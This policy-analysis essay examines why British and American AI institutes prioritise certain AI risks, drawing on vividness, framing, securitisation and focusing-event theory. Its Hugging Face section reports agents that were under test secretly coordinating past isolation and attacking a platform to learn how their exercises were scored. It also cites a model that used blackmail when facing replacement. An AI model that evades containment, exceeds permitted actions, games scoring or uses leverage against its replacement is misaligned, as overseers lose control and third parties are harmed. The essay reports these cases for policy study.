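Only the AI part of an AI-enabled epidemic is unprecedented, so governments' attention to this risk need not contradict Wiener's theory. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in Britain to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It estimated that 42% of adults would name nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction and 37% would name pandemics, but only 9% would name AI. An AI-enabled epidemic combines an unfamiliar danger with two that people already fear, and policymakers remember COVID-19.

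In *Precautions against What?*, Sunstein (2005) argues that availability helps explain why nations fear *different* risks. It can explain why they fear the same ones only where they share the memory, as they do with the pandemic.

The lab's first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. This work would help against natural diseases too, so someone who thought an AI-enabled attack very unlikely could still support most of the spending. The vividness of the risk may have made the money easier to get, but the case for the lab would have been good without it.

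### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes, which are faked sexual images of real people, are marginal in the institutes' work. Yet they are common and inherently visual, with an obvious victim and an obvious culprit. If the institutes ranked risks by how easily examples come to mind, sexual deepfakes ought to be near the top of the list.

A defender of the theory could answer that deepfakes, like heart disease, hurt people a few at a time, and that officials may react more strongly to a disaster that hurts many people at once. But if a risk has to threaten mass death to count as vivid, "vivid" means little more than "catastrophic", and the theory explains nothing that severity doesn't already explain.

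A better defence is that deepfakes did get attention, but from legislators, police and online-safety regulators, who already dealt with sexual images. Vividness could then help explain why a government acts at all, while something else determines which body acts. The institutes' lists mostly reflect how governments divide work between bodies.

Britain's institute also did respond to one vivid harm to individuals, giving chatbots' influence on young people's self-harm as one reason for its societal resilience team. Public interest in this harm has been unusually strong. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that internet search interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. It rose in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides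 linked to chatbots, including Adam Raine's, which led to a lawsuit.

### Loss of control

Films such as *The Terminator* showed people AI escaping human control decades before governments took the idea seriously, so being easy to imagine was not enough to make loss of control an early priority. The films seem to have had the opposite effect, because a risk that people have learned to treat as fiction can seem less likely. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a remark by the astronomer Martin Rees that, with so many "end of the world" productions about, it may be hard to convince the public that real catastrophes could happen. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise worry that audiences will see AI takeover as fiction, like superhero villains.

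Cascades explain the change better. Social pressure can keep a belief quiet as well as spread it. *ARCHES* raised the possibility that AI researchers might not feel comfortable stating their fears honestly, and cited an argument that climate scientists understate risks to avoid looking alarmist. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. After that, officials who raised the subject were much less likely to be ridiculed, and those who knew little about AI had a reason to defer to people who knew more. By October 2025, McCallum was saying that MI5 was looking at potential threats from out-of-control AI and that it would be "reckless" to ignore them (iNFOnews.ca, *MI5 chief says China is a daily threat to UK security*, 2025).

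Wiener's prediction about who worries also holds up fairly well. Three of the British institute's teams work mainly on loss of control, while only one British adult in eleven thought of AI unprompted as a cause of extinction. His theory explains why experts worried first, but not why ministers sided with them before any disaster had occurred. Vividness also can't explain why the American mandate dropped loss of control while British ministers did more about it, since people in both countries had seen the same films and heard the same experts.

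### Officials and voters

The evidence suggests that public demand does not explain officials' choice of risks, since the messages that move voters are mostly about other harms.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested this with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, and so saw each message about three times. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

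Jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Extinction ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether they signed petitions. A forced choice also gives only a ranking, so the extinction messages may have moved people somewhat, but less than the others did. Worry about jobs may not lead to political action either, because people in the focus groups tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. The researchers want the public to mobilise over AI. Still, they are themselves concerned about extinction, so one would not expect them to want a finding that gives campaigners reason to play it down.

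Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons for the weak response. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They reply that viewers in 1983 knew the images of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities. This explanation agrees well with Wiener, but they supplied it after the fact. It is also in tension with Sunstein, because if a horrifying outcome sometimes makes people ignore the odds and sometimes makes them ignore the danger altogether, the psychology is compatible with almost any result.

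Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But when asked to rank problems, people in five countries put AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Better storytelling may help a little, since a 2023 experiment described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggested that vivid stories with a human face can raise concern about AI.

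Longer arguments may persuade people who are willing to sit through them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those new to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and a fifth lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, and the survey could not show whether the effect lasted. But ministers and civil servants also get long briefings from specialists, so in some ways they are more like that audience than like the people in the message test.

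A security official may have read intelligence about poisoners or taken part in an outbreak exercise, while a parent has read about a teenager and a chatbot. Different harms are therefore vivid to each of them, and the institutes' lists reflect the ones that are vivid to officials.

Even for officials, vividness explains only part of the list. Cyberattack fits the theory worst, because most intrusions are invisible, few kill anyone, and a stolen database is hard to picture. Manipulation is even harder to imagine as a single dreadful event. Vividness probably helped work on biological weapons get money and move faster, and it helps explain why the British institute took up self-harm. Officials must have had other reasons for choosing cyberattack and manipulation, and for leaving deepfakes mostly to others.

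## Framing and the move from safety to security

When officials call an intrusion into a hospital's computers an attack, anyone who accepts that word also accepts that somebody is to blame, that the hospital is a victim and that the state should defend it. Scholars of politics and the media call this framing. It might explain choices that vividness cannot, such as the institutes' interest in cyberattacks, which are hard to picture.

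### Problem, cause, judgement, remedy

Many researchers start from the definition in Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame an issue is to pick out certain parts of it and make them more noticeable, so as to promote a particular account of the problem, its cause, who is to blame and the remedy. Suppose a chatbot explains to a stranger how to grow a dangerous bacterium. One official sees a security threat. The problem is a possible attack, a terrorist would cause it and be to blame, and the government should test chatbots for this ability. Another official sees a defective product. The problem is an unsafe chatbot on sale, the company caused it through haste and is to blame, and the government should make the company liable for the damage.

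These officials can agree on every fact and still frame the chatbot differently, because tests can show whether its instructions work but not whether to treat it as a weapon or as a faulty appliance. A frame is also more than a slogan such as "AI arms race," which calls a frame to mind but leaves listeners to work out the remedy. A frame is narrower than a policy image, Baumgartner and Jones's term for the way a whole public has come to think of an issue. People use frames to try to change a policy image, but they often fail.

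### Who or what is to blame

Deborah Stone, an American political scientist, argued in Political Science Quarterly (1989) that people fight over the causes of a problem because the winner largely settles who has to pay or change. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, lists the four types of story she distinguished. In an accidental story, such as one about a flood, nobody is at fault. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly does harm. In a mechanical story, the harm comes through an intermediary, such as a machine, that carries out a design without any will of its own. In an inadvertent story, people act on purpose but cause harm that they did not foresee or neglected to check for.

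Accounts of misuse describe harm that someone intended, while discrimination by a hiring program is usually described as unintended, since the employer wanted good staff and the software firm wanted satisfied customers. Campaigners can strengthen their case by presenting the discrimination as intentional, but they need evidence, for example that the firm knew about the bias and kept selling.

Loss of control is harder to classify as a safety or security risk. It is usually described as an accident, in which well-meaning developers build a system they cannot steer. But a speaker can also cast the system itself as an enemy. Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, came close to this when he renamed the British institute in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he cited an international report led by the computer scientist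 Yoshua Bengio and warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people.

A government that considers only deliberate harm will miss harms that nobody intended. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* compares an exclusive focus on misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

### Securitisation

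In the 1990s, the international relations scholars Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver described a stronger kind of framing, which they called securitisation. In their account, a speaker with some authority presents an issue as an existential threat to something the audience values, such as the nation, and asks for measures outside normal politics, such as emergency powers or secrecy. The issue becomes a security issue only if the audience accepts this claim, whatever the size of the danger. Buzan and Wæver were wary of the practice because it cuts short the usual argument over priorities.

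Kyle's speech meets only part of this definition. He said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", which would normally mean accepting product delays. But he also promised that the institute's testing was no barrier to market access and would not block innovation, and companies continued to take part voluntarily. He therefore described an existential threat without asking for the exceptional measures that the definition also requires. Secrecy is a partial exception. He told the institute to test models from any country and said that it would share the results with allies but could not discuss them in public.

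### An adversary, a weapon and an agency

Misuse suits a security frame because it has everything security officials expect in a threat. Someone intends harm, there is a weapon, and an agency already exists to stop it. Kyle described the risks in almost the same terms. He named the National Cyber Security Centre for hackers who work for hostile states and use AI to write malicious code, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory for chemical and biological weapons, and the Home Office for criminals.

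Biased hiring fits badly into a security framing. The employer is a lawful business, and the harm comes from records of its own past decisions. Britain and the United States both have equality regulators, so the lack of an agency cannot be the whole explanation. But these regulators deal with complaints and lawsuits against ordinary employers, and they have little use for a laboratory that tests the newest models for dangerous abilities.

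Discrimination is also more contested, since political parties disagree about what counts as bias and almost nobody defends nerve gas. Kyle relied on this difference when he said that the institute's staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" because they are scientists and not politicians. Setting bias aside lets a technical body avoid an argument it has no authority to settle. But he left the same scientists to decide which dangers are "the most serious", and that decision also involves values.

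### Three ways to describe a deepfake

The technology behind deepfakes stays the same however anyone describes it, but the description affects who has to act and what they do.

| Frame | Victim | Who is to blame | Who acts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A bank or firm that pays an impostor | Organised criminals | Interior ministry, police, AI safety institute | Test what models can imitate, detect fakes |
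| Sexual abuse | A person whose face appears in a fake sexual image | Whoever made or shared it, and sites that host it | Police, online-safety regulator | Criminal offences, removal of images |
| Work and property | An actor whose likeness a studio reuses | The studio | Unions, courts | Consent and payment by contract |

Kyle framed AI impersonation as fraud, telling the story of attackers who posed as bank officials on a live video call and stole $25 million. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) mentions a Hollywood union that sought safeguards over the use of its members' likenesses. Testing models for criminal uses would not help those actors, because a studio may be using the software as its makers intended, and a contract for actors would not protect the bank.

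The British government did include one kind of sexual deepfake in the institute's work. It asked a new team to find ways to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and it planned to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for this purpose. Kyle said that reports of such images to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year. He did not mention sexual deepfakes of adults, although sharing them without consent was already a crime in England and Wales. Treating AI security as a matter of crime can explain why the institute took up some deepfakes, but not why it chose those of children over those of adults. The greater horror of child abuse and the near-total political agreement about it are more likely reasons.

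### Britain drops "safety"

Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. He told the conference that the change brought the institute into line with what most people would expect it to do. In an interview with the British news company ITN, he said he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", and gave chemical, biological and radiological dangers as examples.

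In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release for the occasion, Kyle promises that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the release's statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, supported the claim of continuity, saying the institute had focused on security from the start.

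Ten days later Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) said that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, or methods of checking that AI systems are safe and responsible to use. Neither involves the institute's testing of the most advanced models.

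Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Fortune (2025) that the government had previously committed to tackling such harms through the AI Safety Institute, and that it was unclear whether it still had a plan to do so elsewhere. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It argued that the partnership showed the government was turning to advanced AI for defence, where weaknesses in the systems could endanger national security.

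The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which it runs with the Home Office, and a leading role in testing foreign models, but its research on weapons, cyberattack, safeguards and human control went on as before. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* documents that the institute's wording also changed. "Societal impacts" became "societal resilience", and references to "unequal outcomes" disappeared from its public material.

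Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, concludes that the British and American bodies now focus only on security risks. The British institute also works on persuasion and self-harm, so this is too strong for Britain, though it is right about discrimination. But if Kyle and Hogarth described the institute's earlier work accurately, it was already doing little on discrimination. In that case the new name did not cause the gap, but it made the gap official and gave the institute a reason to refuse such work later.

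### America drops it too

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". Kyle had appealed to national security to explain why the British institute mattered, whereas Lutnick complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards.

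Much of the security work survived, however. The centre stayed inside NIST, kept relying on voluntary agreements with companies, and still had to test models for the "demonstrable risks" of cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. The change also gave it duties concerning foreign rivals and foreign regulation, and made it the industry's main contact in government. The new task list did not mention loss of control.

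The word "demonstrable" can't fully explain how the risks were selected, though it sounds like a test of evidence. Rachovitsa objects that it makes other harms seem hypothetical, although researchers have documented them in systems already in use. Biased hiring is easier to demonstrate than an epidemic started with a chatbot's help, which has never happened. The three examples fit together because they are all security risks. Loss of control is also a security risk, but it may have been easier to drop because it involved no human enemy and because, in 2025, there was little evidence of it outside tests.

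According to Rachovitsa, NIST also told scientists who work with the centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them. The United States did not take part in the second and third joint tests by the international network of institutes, while Britain helped to lead both. The two governments proposed renaming the network, but the other members refused.

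Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025), at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. The tests for weapons and cyberattack did continue, as MacKenzie says, but the purpose of the body that runs them shifted in the way Carvao describes. The centre's 2026 focus areas support Carvao's view, since they are mostly about promoting American AI and tracking China.

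### Frames in American documents before ChatGPT

Officials had been framing AI for years before any institute existed. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, studied 63 strategic documents, about 2,300 pages, that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. He labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and frames in them. The frames were innovation (AI as a source of growth), ethics (AI as a social and moral concern) and geopolitics (AI as a contest between countries).

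Schiff found that ethics appeared in 57 documents, almost as many as innovation (59) and far more than geopolitics (37). But innovation was the frame that came up most often in 40 documents, compared with 12 for ethics and 4 for geopolitics. Officials tended to raise ethics in introductions and mission statements and say less about it when discussing solutions. Bias or fairness came up in 41 documents, but bias, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values together made up only about 16% of all the problems mentioned.

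Officials also often valued ethics as a means to something else. The Department of Commerce, for example, worried that suspicions of bias might slow the public's acceptance of AI. Kyle made a similar argument for security in 2025, saying that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it, so the institute's work on weapons and hacking would help the economy grow. This suggests that innovation was the main concern all along, at least in Washington, and that governments did not turn to it from ethics in 2025.

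Schiff suggests several reasons why ethical concerns turned into so few policies. Some of these concerns, such as privacy, appear to have technical fixes, while remedying inequality would go beyond what American policymakers tolerate. Agencies also interpret broad ethical aims in terms of the work they already do. Schiff coded everything himself, so there is no measure of how often another reader would have agreed. His documents come mostly from the executive branch and leave out congressional hearings and lobbying.

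Federal strategy documents from before 2021 hardly mention the warnings about AI that well-known people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had already issued. The idea of AI as a catastrophic threat therefore had little influence on federal strategy at that point, but it became influential within about three years.

### Do officials take their frames from the public?

If the public had supplied the frames, the institutes' priorities might simply reflect public opinion. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether it had for 2017 to 2019, using 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used lists of keywords to identify which messages had an innovation, ethics or competition frame. He left out a "safety" frame, which he notes has become more popular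 since.

Two groups can tweet more about AI in the same week by chance or because interest in AI is growing everywhere. Schiff therefore used time-series models, which account for how each group's attention depends on its own past. One set, ARIMA models, compared pairs of groups within the same week. In a week when public tweeting about AI was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets about AI, a 22% rise over their average of 6.7. The rise was 20% for the innovation frame, 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, but the last two results were not statistically significant.

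The other set of models (vector autoregression, or VAR) predicted each group's attention from all three groups' attention over the previous two weeks. Public attention accounted for about 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress had no detectable influence on the public. Again, the public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. The ethics frame's share of AI tweets grew from almost none to about half in Congress but changed little among the public. Something other than ordinary Twitter users seems to have interested Congress in ethics.

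The evidence for a contrast between innovation and ethics is weak. The estimates are 0.46 extra tweets a week for innovation and 0.26 for ethics, each with a standard error of nearly 0.2, calculated from the published significance levels. The difference of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.26, so it could easily be due to chance. The data support the claim that Congress followed public attention to AI, but are too imprecise to establish that it listened on innovation and ignored ethics. People who tweet with #AI are also an odd sample of the public, and Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of cause, since outside events could have moved both groups.

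### Risk management and crisis in 2023

*Governance fix* (Ulnicane, 2024) examines the first international initiatives on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), from the period when the institutes began. These were the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and Britain's Bletchley summit. They mostly framed governance as managing risks and gave the public a small role. Ulnicane calls the result a "governance fix", by analogy with a technological fix, in which experts devise a quick solution and nobody debates what the technology is for.

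*Governance fix for generative AI?*, Ulnicane's summary of that work, adds that the public debate pitted existential risks against immediate ones. Both sides accepted that AI policy was about risk. A critic who wants the institutes to test for bias as well as bioweapons also accepts this, and leaves aside whether a government should steer AI towards particular ends. Ulnicane judges the three expert-led initiatives by the standards of Responsible Innovation, an approach that values public participation and social purpose, so it is unsurprising that they fell short. The finding that they concentrated on risk does not depend on those standards.

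Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, argues that Britain changed its approach to AI over the same months in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. She also argues that the power to set the agenda is becoming a distinct form of power over digital technology. Britain is the strongest case for framing having an effect of its own. In March 2023 the government published a "pro-innovation" policy that relied on existing regulators. By November the same prime minister had hosted a summit on catastrophic risk and founded an institute to study it. The way people talked about AI had changed a great deal by then, with little change in the governing party or its hopes for the technology industry.

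Other things changed besides the framing. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, in March 2023, and the heads of the leading companies had visited Downing Street by May.

### Do frames only follow interests?

A sceptic would say that governments decide what they want and then choose words to suit, and events in 2025 fit this view well. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, links the shift from safety to "action" with commercial and political forces, including more than $100 billion of global AI funding in 2024 and the new American administration. Britain renamed its institute less than four weeks after Donald Trump took office, and just after joining the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's main declaration. On the day of the renaming, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic. In the United States, the new administration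 changed the framing after the election brought it to power.

This explanation works less well for individual risks. A government that wants growth and good relations with AI companies should want to drop loss of control from its agenda, because the obvious remedy, slowing down, would cost the industry more than the remedies for other risks. The American government did drop it, but the British government, which badly wanted growth and courted the same companies, kept it. A sceptic could reply that AI companies benefit from talk of their products' frightening power. But if the same interest could lead a government either to keep the risk or to drop it, that interest doesn't explain either choice.

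Official documents cannot settle whether framing shapes policy, because officials write them after choosing both a policy and the words to defend it. Time-series models can show whose attention moved first, but they cannot rule out a common cause, such as a new product or a lobbying campaign. An experiment that randomly varies how the same issue is framed for officials could give better evidence, and researchers have run one with American state legislators.

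The renamings provide a rougher test. If frames strongly shaped the institutes' work, replacing "safety" with "security" should have changed what the British scientists did, but most of them continued the same research. The clearest addition was the criminal misuse team. Such a team is easier to justify in a security institute than in a safety one, but Kyle could have set it up under the old name.

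## Focusing events and policy windows

A speech or a new name usually changes official attention slowly, but a disaster can change it quickly. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, and the next year Congress ended a long deadlock over oil spill legislation by passing the Oil Pollution Act. Political scientists call a disaster like this a focusing event. If an AI disaster had happened before governments drew up their lists of risks, it might explain why those lists contain weapons, cyberattack and loss of control.

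### Birkland's definition

John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984 and used it loosely, for disasters, for symbols that suddenly catch on, and for the personal experiences of policymakers. In 1997 Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, narrowed it so that researchers could count and compare events. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, give his definition, which has five conditions:

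- The event is sudden, like an earthquake and unlike a drought.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals that harm is possible.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or a "community of interest", such as people who fly.
- The public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time, so officials and companies have little chance to manage the news first.

Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw. In the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) also rules out anything that the main parties to a policy dispute can plan, such as a protest rally.

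DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 did not meet the definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic, this one unfolded over months, and it was not confined to one place. It still had a profound effect on what Congress and the American press discussed. Governments usually notice epidemics through what Kingdon called indicators, meaning measures of a problem that get steadily worse, and a measure that worsens fast enough can change the agenda as much as a disaster can.

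### From the event to the agenda

In Birkland's account, an event with dramatic pictures and sympathetic victims first gets heavy, mostly negative news coverage. Groups that want change then mobilise, presenting the event as proof that policy has failed and their own proposal as the remedy. Their opponents try to limit the debate. After the Exxon Valdez spill, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and named particular spills, while oil companies testified less and talked about spills in general. Officials come under pressure to respond with hearings, reviews or new laws.

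The process can stall at any point. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of money for prevention. Congress mostly passed harsher penalties and more funding for school security, which it had the power to do. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event seldom opens one of Kingdon's policy windows, and that windows more often open after experience of several events has built up.

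A window can also open without a disaster, after a change of government or national mood. It closes when the problem seems solved, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or people can't agree on one solution, according to a summary of Kingdon by the Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that most windows close before anyone uses them.

The American economist Anthony Downs explained in 1972 why public attention fades. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post, reproduces much of his account. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who expect government to solve the problem quickly. Gradually people realise that a solution would require sacrifices, often their own, such as driving less to cut smog. Some get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it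 threatens them, and some get bored. By then another problem is causing alarm. Interest in the old one revives from time to time, and the agencies that governments created to deal with it almost always survive.

Downs thought problems were likely to follow this course if most people did not suffer from them, if their causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if they were not exciting in themselves. Catastrophic AI risk meets the first two conditions, since no catastrophe has happened and AI companies and their customers benefit from the technology. It does not meet the third, because stories about AI escaping human control are exciting. Public interest in it may therefore be easier to revive than interest in a problem like poor public transport.

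His account was based on impressions, not measurements. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested a version of it on the American government. They counted 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the government created, replaced or closed an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and in five areas activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it. This figure is probably too high, because their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve. In transport, one of the five areas, activity per year was lower after the peak than before it. The broad pattern is still plausible, as is their finding that after a peak governments replace organisations more often than they create new ones. The American AI safety institute, now on its third name within the same standards agency, fits that finding well.

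### Warnings without a disaster

Governments founded the first AI safety institutes without any AI disaster to respond to. The table compares the events people most often cite as turning points, and two kinds of present-day harm, with Birkland's conditions for a focusing event.

| | Sudden | Rare | Harmful | Concentrated | Learned of at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | yes | yes | not in itself | no | yes |
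| Open letters, 2023 | yes | no | no, a warning | no | yes |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | yes | to outsiders | yes | yes | nearly |
| Attack on the British welfare ministry, November 2026 | yes | doubtful | yes | yes | the attack, but not AI's part in it |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | each one | no | yes | yes | no, often through lawsuits |
| Mass sexual deepfakes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

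ChatGPT is better described as a demonstration, which a company planned to attract users. It arguably met the condition about harm by revealing that harm was possible, but on that reading any impressive new product would meet the condition, and it would exclude almost nothing. The open letters of 2023, one calling for a pause in AI development and the other ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, were warnings. Their organisers wanted to influence policy and chose when to publish, as the organisers of a rally do.

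A defender of the theory could point to events in neighbouring fields. The pandemic had made governments attentive to biological threats, and the WannaCry malware had disrupted hospitals across England in 2017. Both events probably made it easier to add AI to the work of agencies that already dealt with such dangers. Loss of control had no comparable precedent, yet governments also put it on the agenda at Bletchley.

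### The break-in at Hugging Face

The case that best fits the definition came nearly three years later. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents on a set of exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the exercises were scored.

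Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. Those agents were often unreliable, and some of the relevant activity was missing from the data, so the figures are estimates. Being off by a hundred agents in either direction would not change the kind of event this was, which this report calls misalignment because nobody had asked the agents involved to attack anyone.

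The attack was sudden for outsiders. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face said the attack took place between 9 and 13 July and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. The attack harmed one company and its users, and most of the 17,600 actions the agents took achieved nothing.

It is harder to judge how rare the Hugging Face attack was. In *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*, Saunders quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI published an account of earlier containment failures on 20 July, the day before it admitted its part in the break-in. So the public and officials learned of the attack at almost the same time, but the company had known about the wider problem for longer.

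DeLeo and colleagues note that people responsible for a disaster can escape blame by calling it unforeseeable. That defence was weak here. On 30 July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter in which AI leaders said they "unfortunately expected this moment would arrive" (ARI 2026). They pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, and to a 2025 test in which another Anthropic model used blackmail when it faced replacement.

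The steps that Birkland describes followed within about two weeks, though not in a neat order, because members of Congress did not wait for pressure groups. In the week that OpenAI came forward, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the news "extremely alarming" (Washington Examiner, *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*). Within days, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill under which the Department of Commerce would accredit auditors of AI companies and appoint someone to oversee AI security, according to Lieu's office. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing. Greg Casar's office (2026) published a letter asking the company to release its logs and answer questions by 24 August.

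The groups mobilised at about the same time. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies called for ways to slow the automated development of AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). With so many signatures, their letter may well have been in preparation before the break-in. On 31 July the consumer organisation Public Citizen asked Congress to investigate, in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). The findings of Wijk and colleagues brought a second round of coverage in late August, including Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

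People drew different lessons from the break-in. The Homeland Security Democrats were concerned that the models had overcome their controls and that OpenAI had failed to notice in time. Public Citizen blamed the lack of binding federal rules, and an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) saw the break-in as a reason to take loss of control seriously. Birkland once thought that an event narrows the argument by making the cause of a problem clearer, but he has since changed his mind. The September 11 attacks succeeded partly because hijackers could carry weapons aboard and cockpit doors did not lock, but the debate that followed also covered bomb detectors, airport staff and many other concerns that specialists already had.

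Despite attention in Congress, loss of control was not added to the American centre's mandate. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The break-in began at an American company, but the British government responded most strongly to the danger it exposed.

### The attack on the welfare ministry

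In the last week of November 2026, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some of its services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the attackers had used AI tools. Nobody had yet identified them.

The attack was sudden and harmful, and it struck an identifiable group, the people who depend on the ministry. It was less clearly rare. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the prime minister's statement that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If so, the attack was partly an indicator of a worsening trend. The public learned of the attack before the prime minister said that AI was involved, a judgment he based on the attack's speed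 and nature while the investigation continued. Without that judgment, the public would have seen the attack as another government computer failure.

His response was mostly about computer security in general. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists an urgent investigation, an expert review of lessons for the rest of government, and a rapid check of every department's defences. The government also promised to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would amend the bill to require a review of whether the new rules should also cover government services. That amendment follows fairly directly from an attack on a ministry, but the bill does not, because ministers were already discussing in October how to use it against AI threats.

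### Harms that come one at a time

Mass sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots harmed people far more than the break-in at Hugging Face did, but they fit the definition of a focusing event less well. Each death is sudden, but the deaths happen months apart in different places, and the public often hears of them only when a family sues. Sexual deepfakes accumulate like cases of a disease, and a surge of them may work as an indicator that rises too fast to ignore, as DeLeo and colleagues describe for swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014.

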